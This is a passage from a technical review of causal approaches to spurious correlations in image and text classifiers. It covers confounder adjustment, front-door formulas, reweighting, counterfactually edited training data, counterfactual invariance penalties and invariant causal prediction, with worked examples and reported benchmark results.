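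They then varied the share of the test set's positive notes that came from each source. When a larger share came from intensive care than in training, the adjusted model did better than an ordinary one. With text features from Sentence-BERT, a small language model, its advantage reached 0.04 to 0.06 in area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 1). When the link between source and label was instead stronger in the test set than in training, the ordinary model did better by 0.01 to 0.02, because relying on the source then helped.

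A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), measured how steeply performance changed as the shift grew. In one setting, adjustment reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005 for Sentence-BERT features. Adjustment made little difference for features from Llama 2, a much larger model.

### Substitutes for an unrecorded confounder

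Most image and text datasets do not record confounders. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023) says the ideal experiment, photographing people with every emotion in every context, is impossible. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021) acknowledges that nobody can control for all the confounders if they are unobserved, and that adjustment then needs "some substitutes".

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the usual method. Researchers choose a list of supposed confounder values and represent each by a vector, often the average features of all examples in a class. They weight the values equally or by their frequency in the training set, and feed the vectors to the network along with the image. Running the network once for every value would be slow, so they usually average the vectors first and run it once. The resulting probability only approximates the average of the probabilities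 from separate runs.

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, applied the idea to classifiers that learn new classes from one or five examples each, using features from a pre-trained network. In one of their illustrations, most of the training pictures of dogs show yellow grass, and the classifier mistakes lions on yellow grass for dogs. They treat the knowledge in the pre-trained network as the confounder and divide it up in two ways:

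- They cut the feature vector into equal blocks, for example eight blocks of 64 features, classify from each block separately, and average the eight predictions.
- They take the average features of each pre-training class, weight them by the probability that the new image belongs to that class, and add the result to the image's own features. Here they move the sum inside the network.

Combining both adjustments raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on miniImageNet, a standard benchmark, from 56.3% to 60.1% with one example per class and from 76.4% to 78.0% with five. The method improved every baseline tested. But feature blocks and pre-training classes are hard to interpret as values of a common cause, because every image in a task passes through the same pre-trained network, and something that never varies cannot produce a correlation. Averaging classifiers trained on different features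 often improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to confounding. A measure of whether the classifier relied on the part of the image containing the object rose only from 29.0% to 29.9% with five examples per class.

In Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, the network learns its own substitute for the confounder. An attention mechanism divides the features of an X-ray into a "causal" part and a "confounding" part. The network is trained to predict the diseases from the causal part and to predict every disease equally from the confounding part. It then adds the confounding part of a randomly chosen image to the causal part of another image, and is trained to predict the label of the image that supplied the causal part. Sampling the images with equal probability approximates the sum over z.

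The method's mean AUROC across 14 diseases was 0.857, with a 95% interval of 0.849 to 0.864. The best earlier method scored 0.850, which is inside that interval. Removing the causal module lowered the score to 0.824. These results come from the dataset's standard test split, so they don't measure how the method performs when a correlation changes. The training losses also seem to work against the method's purpose. For example, a chest drain predicts pneumothorax in the training data. One part of the network is trained not to predict any disease, so training pushes the drain out of that part and into the "causal" part.

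In *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) present bottom-up automatic intervention, a method that uses inferred groups of training examples in place of the confounder. They first train BERT, a pre-trained language model, in the ordinary way. They then group the training examples so that this model's errors differ as much as possible between groups, as measured by the penalty used in invariant risk minimisation. They do this grouping once with five groups and once with two.

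Next they train a new model with shared features and a separate final classifier for each of the five groups, and penalise differences between the classifiers' weights. Then they hold the features fixed and repeat the step for the two groups. To make predictions, they average all seven classifiers. The method uses the penalty instead of computing the sum over z.

| Accuracy, % | Ordinary test set | Shifted test set |
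|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 84.5 → 82.3 | 62.4 → 72.7 |
| Whether evidence supports a claim | 85.6 → 90.1 | 63.1 → 69.1 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 91.0 → 84.2 | 33.5 → 65.0 |

Random groups gave no improvement on the shifted test set for the first task, so the choice of groups matters. However, Yu and colleagues chose which saved version of the model to report by its accuracy on the shifted test sets, so those figures are optimistic. The procedure also doesn't require the groups to correspond to a common cause. Yu and colleagues found that the two-group division mainly separated easy examples from hard ones.

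### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment does not require anyone to observe the confounder U. It requires a mediator M that transmits the whole effect of X on Y, as in X → M → Y, and that U does not affect directly. Since no open back-door path links X and M, the effect of X on M is simply P(m | x). The effect of M on Y is confounded through the path M ← X ← U → Y, but holding X fixed blocks it, so we can adjust for X. Combining the two steps gives

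P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

Here x is the image in question, and x′ ranges over all images. Yang, Huang and Wei (2023) chose this formula in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* because back-door adjustment requires their network's pre-training data, which they did not have. Their mediator consists of patches of the network's features.

Mao, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition*, derive a formula of almost the same form. They define Y as the label a person gives to the image, and assume that an unobserved "concept" influences both. They prove that P(Y | do(X)) remains the same when only the way images arise changes, but also that images and labels alone do not determine it. To estimate it, they add three assumptions:

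- An image consists of low-level content, such as patches of colour and texture, and the factors the labeller uses, such as the shape of a bird. The concept confounds only the low-level content with the label.
- A network's representation R of the image keeps all the information about the factors the labeller uses.
- A second network, given R from one image and the pixels of another, predicts the label a person would give to the first image's shape combined with the second image's low-level content.

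R replaces M in the formula. Mao and colleagues point out that R is not exactly a mediator, because it stands in for both the image and the factors inside the image.

In training, they combine R with loose patches from another image of the same class. The patches hide the overall shape, so the network can get texture and background from them but needs R for the shape. At test time, they combine R with patches from 256 random training images and average the predictions, so that the background no longer biases the result towards any class. The table compares ordinary training with their network, first without the averaging and then with it. For Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on both kinds of background, it shows the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background.

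| Accuracy on shifted images, % | Ordinary training | Single pass | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds, ten classes | 8.3 | 38.8 | 51.4 |
| Waterbirds, worst combination | 52.0 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes, one set of features | 27.4 | 24.9 | 29.5 |

Most of the improvement on digits and birds came before any averaging, so it is due to the network's design and training rather than to the causal formula. On sketches, averaging accounts for all of the improvement. Accuracy on the training distribution fell from 99.5% to 82.9% for digits, but only from 97.3% to 96.8% for birds.

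The third assumption is the hardest to check because no one has labelled the shape of one image combined with the texture of another, so there are no data to compare the network's predictions with. In training, both images belong to the same class, but at test time they usually do not, so the network has to extrapolate.

### What it means to set a whole image

In the hospital calculation, X was a single mark. For an image classifier, X is the entire image, and do(X = x) means replacing the scanner's output with a particular image. If Y is the disease, replacing the image cannot change it. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) likens patterns in brain scans to symptoms of the disease. In such an anticausal task, P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) for every image, so a classifier that estimated this quantity correctly would give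 every patient the same probability.

The adjustment formula gives a different answer because its premise fails. The arrow from Y to X is itself a back-door path, and it contains no variable to hold fixed. Suppose the sign from the earlier label shift example also appears here, on 80% of images of sick patients and 10% of images of healthy ones. When the sign is present, the probability of disease is 0.970 in hospital A and 0.667 in hospital B. The formula returns their average, 0.818, although setting the image would leave the probability at 0.5. The average may be useful for prediction, but it is not the effect of an intervention. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the graph for their text classifier "non-causal".

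One reply, familiar from the dispute over whether image classification is causal, is that Y is the annotator's verdict. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest testing whether this applies by asking if digitally editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Editing could have changed a dermatologist's visual judgement of a lesion, but not a biopsy result.

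If Y is the annotator's judgement, P(Y | do(X)) depends on the image again, but adjustment may be unnecessary. If annotators see only the image, the hospital can influence the label only through the image. There is then no open back-door path, P(Y | X, z) is the same in every hospital, and the adjustment formula gives P(Y | X). A network that fails on cows on beaches would then have learned the annotators' rule badly, perhaps because it saw too few such pictures, rather than because of confounding. Adjustment can make a difference when annotators know something that is not in the image. Castro and colleagues give the example of radiology reports, whose conclusions may draw on blood tests.

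Yue and colleagues instead define Y as the classifier's output. They describe the step from image to label as a reasoning process and argue that the anticausal view does not suit classes that share features, such as lions and dogs, which both have soft fur. But running a trained network on an image already gives the effect of that image on the network's output.

Even in a causal task, the formula is hard to apply when x is a whole image. It needs P(Y | x, z) for the same image in every hospital, but a real image comes from only one. If networks can tell which scanner produced an image, as Bender and colleagues found, hospital A has no images resembling those from hospital B, so the probability for a hospital B image in hospital A is a guess. *TAPB*, which describes a classifier that predicts whether a drug binds to a protein, reports the same difficulty. It calls exact back-door adjustment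 infeasible because each protein sequence belongs to only one value of the confounder, and nobody observes that value.

### Adjustment as reweighting

Multiplying and dividing the adjustment formula by P(x | z) turns it into

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(x, y, z) / P(x | z).

This is the same as giving each example the weight 1/P(x | z) and then counting. In the hospital data, a marked image from A gets the weight 1/0.9 and one from B gets 1/0.1. The marked images then represent 400 + 100 sick patients and 100 + 400 healthy ones, which again gives 0.5. This works when x is a mark that is either present or absent, but not when x is a whole image, because almost every image is unique and nobody can estimate its probability.

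In an anticausal task, it makes more sense to imagine setting the label. The hospital meets the back-door criterion for the effect of Y on X, so P(x | do(y)) = Σ_z P(x | y, z) P(z), and the weights become 1/P(y | z). These are easy to estimate because they depend only on the proportion of sick patients in each hospital. *Causal bootstrapping* (2019) resamples training data with weights of this kind. In its example, brightness affects both which digits appear and how their images look, and a classifier trained on the resampled images reached more than 90% accuracy. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (2021) notes that this approach requires the confounder only before training, not for prediction.

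The table shows the probability of disease for each combination of sign and mark in the hospital example.

| Image | Ordinary training | Back-door sum | Label reweighting | True P(Y = 1 given do(X)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and mark | 0.958 | 0.818 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Sign only | 0.738 | 0.818 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| Mark only | 0.387 | 0.262 | 0.182 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.072 | 0.262 | 0.182 | 0.5 |

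Both the back-door sum and label reweighting keep the influence of the sign and remove the influence of the mark. The reweighted values are correct for any hospital where half the patients are sick. The shortcut of averaging before computing the probability happens to give the same values here if we average log-odds, because the odds of disease in the two hospitals, 4 and 1/4, cancel.

Reweighting removes only the correlation that the recorded variable creates. If doctors in both hospitals insert drains, the drains still predict the disease within each hospital, and the reweighted classifier will use them. Reweighting also makes examples of rare combinations very influential. Here, the ten sick patients with marked images in hospital B each count four times as much as a sick patient in A. If B had no sick patients, no choice of weights could make up for their absence.

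## Changing features directly: edited images and texts

Unlike reweighting, editing can supply combinations of features and labels that a dataset lacks. A person or a program takes an existing example, changes a feature that should not matter, keeps the label, and adds the result to the training set.

In the two-bit example, suppose we copy every training example and reverse the colour in the copy, keeping the shape and label the same. Colour then disagrees with the label half the time, whatever the shape. ERM on the enlarged dataset therefore gives the shape predictor, 0.5 · X1, whose loss is 0.375 in every environment. This works with one training environment, whereas invariant risk minimisation, which learns from unedited data, has to compare several.

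Keeping the label after changing the colour assumes that colour does not cause the label. This is correct under models A and B but wrong under model C. The data fit all three models, so the editor has to know from some other source which feature to change. Reversing the shape instead would give the predictor 0.7 · X2, whose test loss is 1.305, compared with 0.985 for ERM on the unedited data.

### Pictures from a steered generator

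Mao, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, applied the idea to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ladles often appear in someone's hand, and a standard classifier mistook a hand-held broom for a ladle. To weaken such correlations, they built a new training set in five steps:

1. They took BigGAN, a network that turns a class name and a vector of random numbers into a realistic picture of that class.
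2. They found the main directions in which BigGAN's internal activations vary. Moving along one of them changes the rotation, scale or background of the picture, in much the same way for every class.
3. They chose one of 60 directions, moved a random distance along it, and generated a picture with the class unchanged. The rule was the same for every class, so the altered property carried no information about the label.
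4. They transferred the style of these pictures to real photographs.
5. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original, generated and restyled images together.

They also proved a bound on P(y | do(x)), where y is the label an annotator gives to image x. Let Z be the property that the generator alters and C an unobserved common cause of background and label. Adjusting for C would give Σ_c P(y | x, z, c) P(c). Nobody observes C, but we can separate the part that the data determine:

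P(y | do(x)) = P(x, y | z) + Σ_c P(y | x, z, c) [P(c) − P(x, c | z)].

Each unknown P(y | x, z, c) lies between 0 and 1. The brackets are never negative, because the intervention makes Z independent of C, and they add up to 1 − P(x | z). Therefore

P(x, y | z) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y | z) + 1 − P(x | z).

Dropping z gives the bound used in the two-bit example, where the effect of shape lay between 0.375 and 0.875. The interval has width 1 − P(x | z), so interventions that make x more probable narrow it, and Mao and colleagues chose their settings accordingly. But P(x | z) is tiny for a whole image. Their estimate of its logarithm rose from −5.30 without intervention to −5.11 with a strong one. If these are natural logarithms, the width fell only from 0.995 to 0.994. The theorem can rank interventions but hardly constrains the effect.

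Adding steered BigGAN pictures to the training data gave modest but consistent gains. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to break the usual links between objects and their backgrounds and viewpoints, a small network's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 22.3%. When training also included random rotations and colour changes, it rose from 24.4% to 27.0%. Unsteered BigGAN pictures gave only 20.6% and 23.7% in the two cases, so the gains came from the steering. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose slightly.

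Images generated without steering help little because BigGAN was trained on the same photographs and reproduces their correlations. Steering breaks only the correlations that the chosen directions affect. If BigGAN generated a hand with nearly every ladle and none of the chosen directions removed the hand, it would remain in the edited images.

Gains can also be limited to the edited feature. An older method in the comparison restyles training photographs so that the classifier relies less on texture. It reduced the small network's errors on blurred and noisy images but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy from 20.5% to 18.4%.

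### Using the classifier's mistakes to choose the edit

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) do not need to name the unwanted feature in advance. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to alter a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher" then compares the two images. If the true class is still the same, they add the new image to the training set with its original label. They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

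The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and unwanted feature. The first four tasks used 1,000 images and a very strong correlation. The last task used 1,507 images of rat ovaries, in which the correlation occurred naturally.

| Task | Unwanted feature | Ordinary training, % | Best other method, % | Edited images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
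| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of follicle | Follicle size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

On the first two tasks, the method still worked when the correlation was complete and the training set contained no examples of the rare combinations.

The teacher in most of these experiments was a second network trained on data without the correlation. Anyone who had such data could train the classifier on it directly, so the results mainly show what accurate feedback can achieve. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a test on the square images, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance level.

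The quality of the editor matters as much. On the tissue slides, replacing the diffusion editor with three earlier ones gave 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%. The first was no gain, and the other two were losses. Edits can go wrong by altering more than intended. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that editors guided by text prompts rely on correlations in their training data, so even a small edit can cause unrelated changes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adds a penalty for altering correlated features during the edit, but this again requires someone to identify those features.

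### Texts rewritten by people and by language models

Editors can also change the label and leave everything else alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive reviews as negative, without unnecessary changes. A word such as "horror", which is more common in negative reviews, then usually appears in both the positive and the negative version, so it no longer predicts the label.

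The final datasets contain edits by 518 workers. The first has 2,440 film reviews, each paired with one rewritten version, with 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing. The second has 9,064 edited sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The project cost $10,778.

The table shows accuracy on the original and rewritten test reviews for a linear classifier (a support vector machine) and for BERT.

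| Training reviews | Linear: original, % | Linear: rewritten, % | BERT: original, % | BERT: rewritten, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because the training sets are the same size. Including rewritten reviews lowered each classifier's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points and raised the linear classifier's accuracy on rewritten reviews by 33 points. BERT's accuracy on rewritten reviews rose by nine points, since it was already higher.

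A classifier might do well on rewritten reviews merely because it has learned how crowd workers rewrite, and BERT could distinguish original from rewritten reviews 77.3% of the time. Tests on text from other sources are therefore more informative. With the mixed training set, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. One of the five models did slightly worse on Amazon reviews. The evidence for sentence pairs is less favourable. BERT's accuracy fell by four points on the original SNLI test set, and Huang, Liu and Bowman reported in 2020 that edited SNLI data did not make classifiers generalise better than unedited data.

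Language models can now do the rewriting. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) finds two-word phrases strongly tied to one label, has a language model rewrite the first sentence so that the label changes, and uses several models to check the result. The aim is for each phrase to occur about equally often with conflicting labels.

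That balance does not guarantee that a classifier will ignore the phrase. In the two-bit example, suppose we add a copy of every example with the label reversed, the colour unchanged, and a shape that always matches the new label. Colour now agrees with the label exactly half the time, but the best predictor still uses it. It outputs 0.91 when shape and colour are both 1, and 0.64 when shape is 1 and colour is −1. Colour still helps because shape disagrees with the label only in the original examples, where colour usually agrees with the label. If shape also disagreed with the label in 25% of the copies, the best predictor would not use colour.

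Small edits may also teach a classifier too little. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They found that looser machine-written versions sometimes improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did. *CoBA* (2025), which generates text to counter several biases at once, cautions that data made for one model may not help another.

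### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what training on edited examples tries to achieve. Let Z be information that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen had Z been z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

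except in cases with total probability zero. This is a condition at Pearl's third level, since it compares two versions of the same case. The shape predictor meets it for colour in models A and B. The ERM predictor does not, because changing the colour changes its output.

Ordinary data never contain both versions of a case. However, Veitch and colleagues proved that an invariant predictor must satisfy an independence condition that we can test if the data record Z:

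- In an anticausal task, f(X) is independent of Z given Y.
- In a causal task where a common cause links Z and Y, and selection plays no part, f(X) is independent of Z.
- In a causal task where selection links them and there is no common cause, f(X) is independent of Z given Y, provided that the part of the input unaffected by Z, together with Z, contains everything the input reveals about the label.

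The method imposes a condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between values of Z. The conditional penalty measures the same difference among examples with the same label.

The two-bit example shows what happens if we choose the wrong penalty. Suppose the label causes the shape, and a common cause links colour to the label with the same probabilities as before. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the shape predictor incurs no conditional penalty, while any predictor that uses colour does. But shape and colour are correlated overall, so the shape predictor's average output differs between the two colours and it incurs a marginal penalty. The only functions with zero marginal penalty are constants and functions of whether shape and colour match. Neither kind predicts the label at all, so strictly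 enforcing the marginal penalty raises the loss from 0.375 to 0.5.

The conditional penalty can do similar harm in a causal task. Suppose people who review books write more positively than other reviewers and also give more "helpful" votes. Among reviews with many votes, some of the positive ones got their votes because they are about books, so the negative ones tend to be better written. A predictor that used only writing quality would give different outputs for positive and negative reviews with the same label, and the conditional penalty would discourage it.

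Experiments with BERT agreed with the theory. In one anticausal task, predicting from a review whether a product was clothing, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the conditional penalty made it less sensitive. In a causal task, predicting whether readers found a review helpful, the classifier was more accurate with the marginal penalty than with the conditional one when the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. An unpenalised classifier did worse than guessing when that link changed a lot.

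Satisfying the independence condition does not prove invariance. A function that outputs 1 when shape and colour match, and −1 otherwise, has the same distribution of outputs for both colours, yet changing the colour always reverses its output. Veitch and colleagues consider this gap unavoidable with observational data. Their theory also assumes that the part of the input unaffected by Z is statistically independent of Z, apart from any dependence through the label. If another common cause links them, the penalty removes useful information.

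### Matching the classifier's sensitivity to a causal effect

Both editing and invariance penalties require a decision about which features should not matter. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, replace this yes-or-no decision with a number. For each recorded attribute a, they first estimate its average effect on the label,

TEₐ = P(Y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(a = 0)).

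They then train the classifier f so that editing the attribute in the input changes the output by the same amount. If x has the attribute and x′ₐ is the same input edited to lack it, the loss is

ordinary loss + R · Σₐ E[(f(x) − f(x′ₐ) − TEₐ)²],

where R sets the strength of the penalty. An attribute with no effect on the label should have no effect on the output, and one with a moderate effect should keep a moderate influence.

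In model A, changing the shape from −1 to 1 raises the average label from −0.5 to 0.5, and changing the colour has no effect. The shape predictor's output changes in the same way, so its penalty is zero. In model B, neither feature affects the label. With correct estimates, only a constant classifier would have zero penalty, even though shape still predicts the label in every environment, so Kumar and colleagues offer no guarantee for anticausal tasks.

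For causal tasks, they identify two situations in which the data determine the effect. In the first, annotators label each example from the input alone and we know how changing the attribute changes the input, so we can average P(Y | x) over the edited inputs. In the second, the data record every attribute that affects the label. Outside these situations, an unobserved common cause can distort the estimate. Even within them, a strong correlation leaves few examples to estimate from.

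In their own tests, the estimates were worst where the classifier is most likely to rely on the unwanted attribute. One test used a synthetic text dataset in which that attribute had no true effect but matched a second attribute, which did affect the label, in 99% of examples. Their main estimator put the effect at 0.15 when the second attribute was recorded in the data and 0.70 when it was not. In a set of tweets, it put the effect of the author's race on sentiment at 0.02 when race and sentiment were uncorrelated and 0.37 when they matched 99% of the time.

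In defence of the method, they prove that for a simplified linear classifier, the estimates only need to rank causal attributes far enough above the others. On the tweets, their classifier was also the least sensitive to edits the language model GPT-3 made to race-specific wording, and its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. However, this lower sensitivity is to be expected, because the classifier was trained on edits of this kind.

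### Edits as a test of a trained classifier

The same edits can show which features a trained classifier uses. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) automate this with StyleGAN, an image generator with 9,088 internal controls, many of which affect a single visible property. Their program generates an image, finds the controls to which the classifier is most sensitive, and changes them one at a time. If the classifier's score falls by more than 40%, a model that handles both images and text judges whether the edit changed anything relevant to the task. If it didn't, the classifier is using a feature it shouldn't.

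Two classifiers that detect glasses in portraits had similar test accuracies, 99.7% and 99.2%, but differed in the share of influential edits that changed only irrelevant features. For the first, a fully trained convolutional network, the share was 86 of 415, and the features included eyebrow height and clothing. For the second, which kept its pre-trained features fixed, it was 113 of 168, and the features included face width and lighting.

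The controls are not perfectly separate, so removing the glasses may also alter the eyebrows. Chen and colleagues count such an edit as relevant and ignore the side effect, so they may miss some irrelevant features. They also retrained the first classifier's final layer on a mixture of original and generated images. Its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out generated images but stayed at 99.7% on ordinary photographs, so it is unclear whether the repair helps with anything other than StyleGAN's edits.

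*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests text classifiers in a similar way. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes short code to detect each one. Statistical tests select the patterns that correlate with a label. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the rewrites. Finally, UNMASK measures how much removing the pattern lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

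In a large set of sentence pairs, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, on six. The odds of one pattern's label were ten times higher in the data when the pattern was present, but the pattern had no effect on either model. A classifier therefore does not necessarily use a correlation in its training data. The detection code can also mark which training examples contain each pattern. Reweighting the examples with these marks, combined with a second model that captures the biases, raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test set where word overlap is misleading.

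Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. Removing one pattern often removes others that occur with it, so the measured fall is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label. A classifier that ignored the pattern but correctly changed its answer in the other 6% of cases could show an average fall of up to 0.06, and the program counts an average fall of more than 0.03 as evidence of reliance.

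## Why causal relations are expected to hold across environments

Editing features works only if someone already knows which features should not matter. Methods that compare environments try to learn this from the data instead. They rest on an argument with five steps:

1. Environments differ because of interventions, each of which replaces one or more equations in the same structural causal model.
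2. None of the interventions replaces the equation for the label.
3. The label therefore depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment.
4. Its dependence on other features varies between environments.
5. A dependence that does not vary is therefore causal.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognising in 1943 that invariance can be inferred from causes. The reverse inference, from invariance to causes, is much newer. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) made it the basis of a statistical method.

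### From causes to invariance

Suppose the label is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. If neither the function nor the distribution of the noise changes, the label's distribution given its causes stays the same even if the causes' own distribution changes. In model A of the two-bit example, where shape causes the label, we could set the shape to 1 on 90% of images instead of 50%, and the label would still match the shape 75% of the time.

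Invariance across environments applies to the complete set of direct causes, but not always to each cause alone. Suppose that Y = X1 + X3 + noise and X3 = c·X1 + noise, where c is 0 in one environment and 1 in another. Regressing Y on both causes gives each a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 + c, which is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, even though X1 is a direct cause of Y.

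Environments may also differ for reasons other than interventions. Suppose we split the pooled two-bit data by colour and treat the two groups as environments. The label is 1 for 94% of the shape-1 images in one group and 35% in the other. Under model A, shape is the label's only direct cause and nobody has intervened on anything. The percentages differ because colour is an effect of the label. Peters and colleagues show that a split is safe if it uses a variable that the label does not influence, such as one that precedes the label in time.

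The assumption that no intervention affects the label's equation is also open to doubt. For example, annotators may receive new instructions, and in an anticausal task, a change in the proportion of sick patients is itself an intervention on the label. Arjovsky and colleagues relax the assumption slightly by allowing the amount of noise in the label to vary within a finite range, as long as the average label for given values of its direct causes stays the same.

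Unobserved common causes create a similar problem even when the label's equation never changes. Suppose H influences both X and Y, with X = H + noise and Y = X + H + noise, where H and both noises have variance 1. Regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of 1.5 in ordinary data, but 1 in an experiment that sets X at random. Y's dependence on its direct causes, X and H, is stable, but a model cannot use H for prediction if H is unobserved.

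If an image's label causes its features, as in model B, then none of those features is a direct cause of the label. The reasoning from causes to invariance implies only that the proportion of each label stays the same across environments. It gives no reason to expect a stable relation between the label and any feature, including the outline of a cow.

Finally, the label's dependence on a non-causal feature varies only if some environment changes that feature. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues tested this on simulated data, using a program that searches for the most predictive set of features with a stable relation to the label. When all the training environments had the same distribution, the program kept every feature. When the environments included interventions on one, two or three non-causal features, it often excluded those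 features but usually kept the other non-causal ones.

### From invariance back to causes

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a stable dependence must be causal. It is valid only if the dependence on every non-causal feature varies across environments, which cannot be confirmed from the data. In model B, shape is an effect of the label, but the rate at which it does not match the label is 25% in both training environments and at test. Inferring causation from this stability would lead to the wrong conclusion that shape causes the label.

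If the environments also change the label's equation, the inference can mistake an effect for a cause and reject the true cause. This happens in model C, where colour causes the label and the label causes shape, because only shape then has a stable correlation with the label.

The inference is safer when the environments are more varied. If model B is correct, a new environment can change how the label produces the shape. If the two disagree 40% of the time there, the probability that an image with shape 1 has label 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. A few hospitals or camera sites provide only a small sample of those interventions.

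Lopez-Paz quotes the physicist Max Born on a parallel case, the length of a rigid body. Length stays the same under all the changes of viewpoint used in classical mechanics, so physicists regarded it as a property of the body itself. But it varies under the wider set of changes used in relativity.

A false conclusion about causes does not necessarily harm a classifier. A cow's outline helps predict the label as long as the relation between them stays the same, whichever causes the other. Accurate prediction depends on whether a dependence that was stable in training remains stable at test. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that nobody can test this on the training data. They believe that no substantial claim about unseen environments is possible without assuming this kind of stability.

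Researchers tested how well the assumption works on measurements of gene activity in yeast. One environment contained 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other 1,479 samples, each with one gene deleted. For each target gene, they chose ten other genes as possible predictors, searched for a subset with a stable relation to the target, and predicted the target's activity in a held-out sample in which one of the ten was deleted.

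In 39 problems the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and ordinary regression on the pooled data did well. In 269 problems the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and regression on the stable subset made fewer severe errors than ordinary regression. Looking for stable features gave no advantage on a dataset of school results, where the environments probably differed less.

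### Invariant causal prediction

The method of Peters and colleagues, invariant causal prediction (ICP), avoids many false conclusions by considering every stable set of features instead of choosing one. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the label depends on that subset in the same way in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets for which the test rejects the hypothesis.
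3. Return only the features that belong to all the remaining subsets.

For linear models, one version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data. It then checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted labels, have the same mean and variance in each environment.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

P(every returned feature is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α.

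The set of direct causes satisfies the hypothesis, so the test keeps it with probability at least 1 − α. When the test keeps it, every feature shared by all the kept subsets is a direct cause. The guarantee holds for any number of tested subsets because it depends only on the test of the set of direct causes.

The table applies ICP to the two-bit example with unlimited data. The first row uses only the original two training environments. The other rows add a third environment, and the probabilities describe that environment. ICP always rejects the subsets containing colour because their relation to the label already differs between the first two environments.

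| Third environment | Label is 1 | Label is 1, given shape 1 | Subsets kept | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | Empty set, shape | Nothing |
| Model A, shape is 1 on 80% of images | 0.65 | 0.75 | Shape | Shape |
| Model B, shape disagrees with label 40% of the time | 0.50 | 0.60 | Empty set | Nothing |
| Model B, label is 1 on 80% of images | 0.80 | 0.92 | None | Nothing |

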